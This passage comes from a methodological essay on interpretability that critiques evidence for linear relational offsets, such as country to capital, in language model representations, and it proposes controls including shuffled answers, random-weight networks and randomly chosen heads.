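Neighbouring words can also share a coordinate for reasons unrelated to the relation. If a component tracked a word's position in the prompt, q, p and a would rise together from the first example to the fifth. R² would then be high for any task, and shuffling the answers would destroy this link too. In a second control, Lee and Vijayan replaced each answer with a neutral token from the same prompt, such as a line break, and R² was again close to zero. This is some evidence against the position explanation, but a neutral token is a different kind of token from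 an answer and may come from a different example. Shuffling answers only among examples at the same position in the prompt would be a better check.

The scores for other tasks give some reason for suspicion. Athletes and their sports, a many-to-one relation that no constant offset can represent exactly, scored at least as high as capitals in five of the six models. Antonyms scored nearly as high. Lee and Vijayan did not test whether the fitted equation picks Paris over other capitals, the test that would rule out an L that erases the subjects.

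The disturbance experiment supports a narrower claim, that the best components matter to the prediction. At five middle layers, it doubled the separator's coordinates along the three best components and compared this with a change of equal size along the three worst. Changing the best components usually changed the answer, and changing the worst rarely did. Gemma was an exception on products and their companies, where the answer changed 9% of the time for the best components and 6% for the worst. The experiment also counted any change of answer, whereas an offset would have to predict the new answer.

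### Choosing the subspace after seeing the pairs

Choosing L after seeing the pairs can make almost any relation look like a translation. Subtracting the mean offset from each of the n pairs' offsets leaves n remainders that sum to zero. These remainders span at most n − 1 dimensions, so an L that discards only those dimensions makes the offset exactly constant across the pairs. For 24 countries and vectors of length 4,096, L has to discard at most 23 dimensions and can keep the other 4,073.

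Such an L normally keeps the countries distinct, so adding the offset takes each country exactly to its own capital, and L also passes the test against other candidates. The same construction works if the capitals are shuffled or the vectors are random. It fails only on new pairs, whose offsets deviate in directions that L has not discarded.

The method that Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used in *The Geometry of Concepts* is open to this objection. In early layers of Gemma-2-2B, the representations of Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern were far from forming a parallelogram. The main direction in which the offsets varied reflected word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. To remove such distractions, they applied linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding directions in which offsets of the same relation are similar and offsets of different relations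 differ.

The parallelograms became much better. But this method uses the relation labels to select directions in which the offsets agree, so agreement on the pairs used for fitting is weak evidence. The finding about word length is more informative, because word length should not affect a test for meaning.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau have a good reply to the objection, because earlier work had identified their heads on a different task. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025) gave models a string of random tokens followed by a multi-token word, such as "waxwing", and then repeated the random tokens. They copied each head's output from this prompt into one where the first half had been replaced, and measured how much this raised the probability of the word's second token. A head that raises it probably carries the whole word rather than just the next token. To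 find token heads, they used random tokens throughout and measured the probability of the next one.

No step involved an analogy or an offset. The number of heads, 80, came from a translation experiment that copied the concept heads' outputs from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one. Copying the outputs of about 80 heads worked best for getting the model to give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese.

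This rules out the construction with 23 discarded directions, since nobody fitted L to the capitals. The researchers could still choose the phrase before each word and the layer, among other things, and for the rank test they used each task's best layer. Testing four versions of the vectors (raw, concept, token and all heads) also gave them four chances of a high score. But concept heads helped on meaning and token heads on spelling, as one would predict from how the heads were found. Repeating the test with 80 randomly chosen heads would show how much of the gain depends on these particular heads.

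*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights as a control. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. A simple probe on a language model with random weights still predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success, presumably from the words themselves. Related words often share letters or tokens, so some spelling offsets could also appear with random weights.

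### From arrangement to computation

If an offset holds on new pairs and identifies the right object, the model arranges countries and capitals in parallel within the subspace. Like any result from a two-context design, this describes how the model represents them, and the model may not add the offset when it names a capital.

When Feucht, Todd and colleagues replaced the outputs of the concept heads in Llama-2-7b with their averages, the model got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Removing the token heads had roughly the opposite effect. This is some causal evidence that the concept heads carry meanings the model uses, but the experiment did not test capitals or adding an offset.

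The projected offset also predicts only Lo, not the full object vector. In the three-dimensional example, it gives the capital's meaning without its spelling, and a model needs both to produce the right token. Searching a list of known capitals supplies the spelling. Without such a list, a shortcut needs another way to fill in the discarded directions, which may again require a matrix.

A tester could check whether the model uses the offset by adding it at the last position of a prompt, after information about the country has reached that position. The change should stay within the directions that L keeps, and the score should be how often each new country's own capital becomes the top token. A random change of the same length within the same subspace would serve as a control.

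Even if intervening on a subspace changes a model's answer, the model may not store the feature there. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such an intervention can act through a pathway that is normally inactive. The paper describes a direction with two parts. One differs between prompts but has no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but hardly differs between prompts. Copying the coordinate along this direction from one prompt to another disturbs the second part, which changes the answer.

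They found such directions in the hidden activations of feed-forward blocks, using a search that optimized for an effect on the output. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, and taking L from heads found on another task avoids that kind of search. A tester could also check whether the model's own update at that position, projected by L, matches the offset that the intervention adds.
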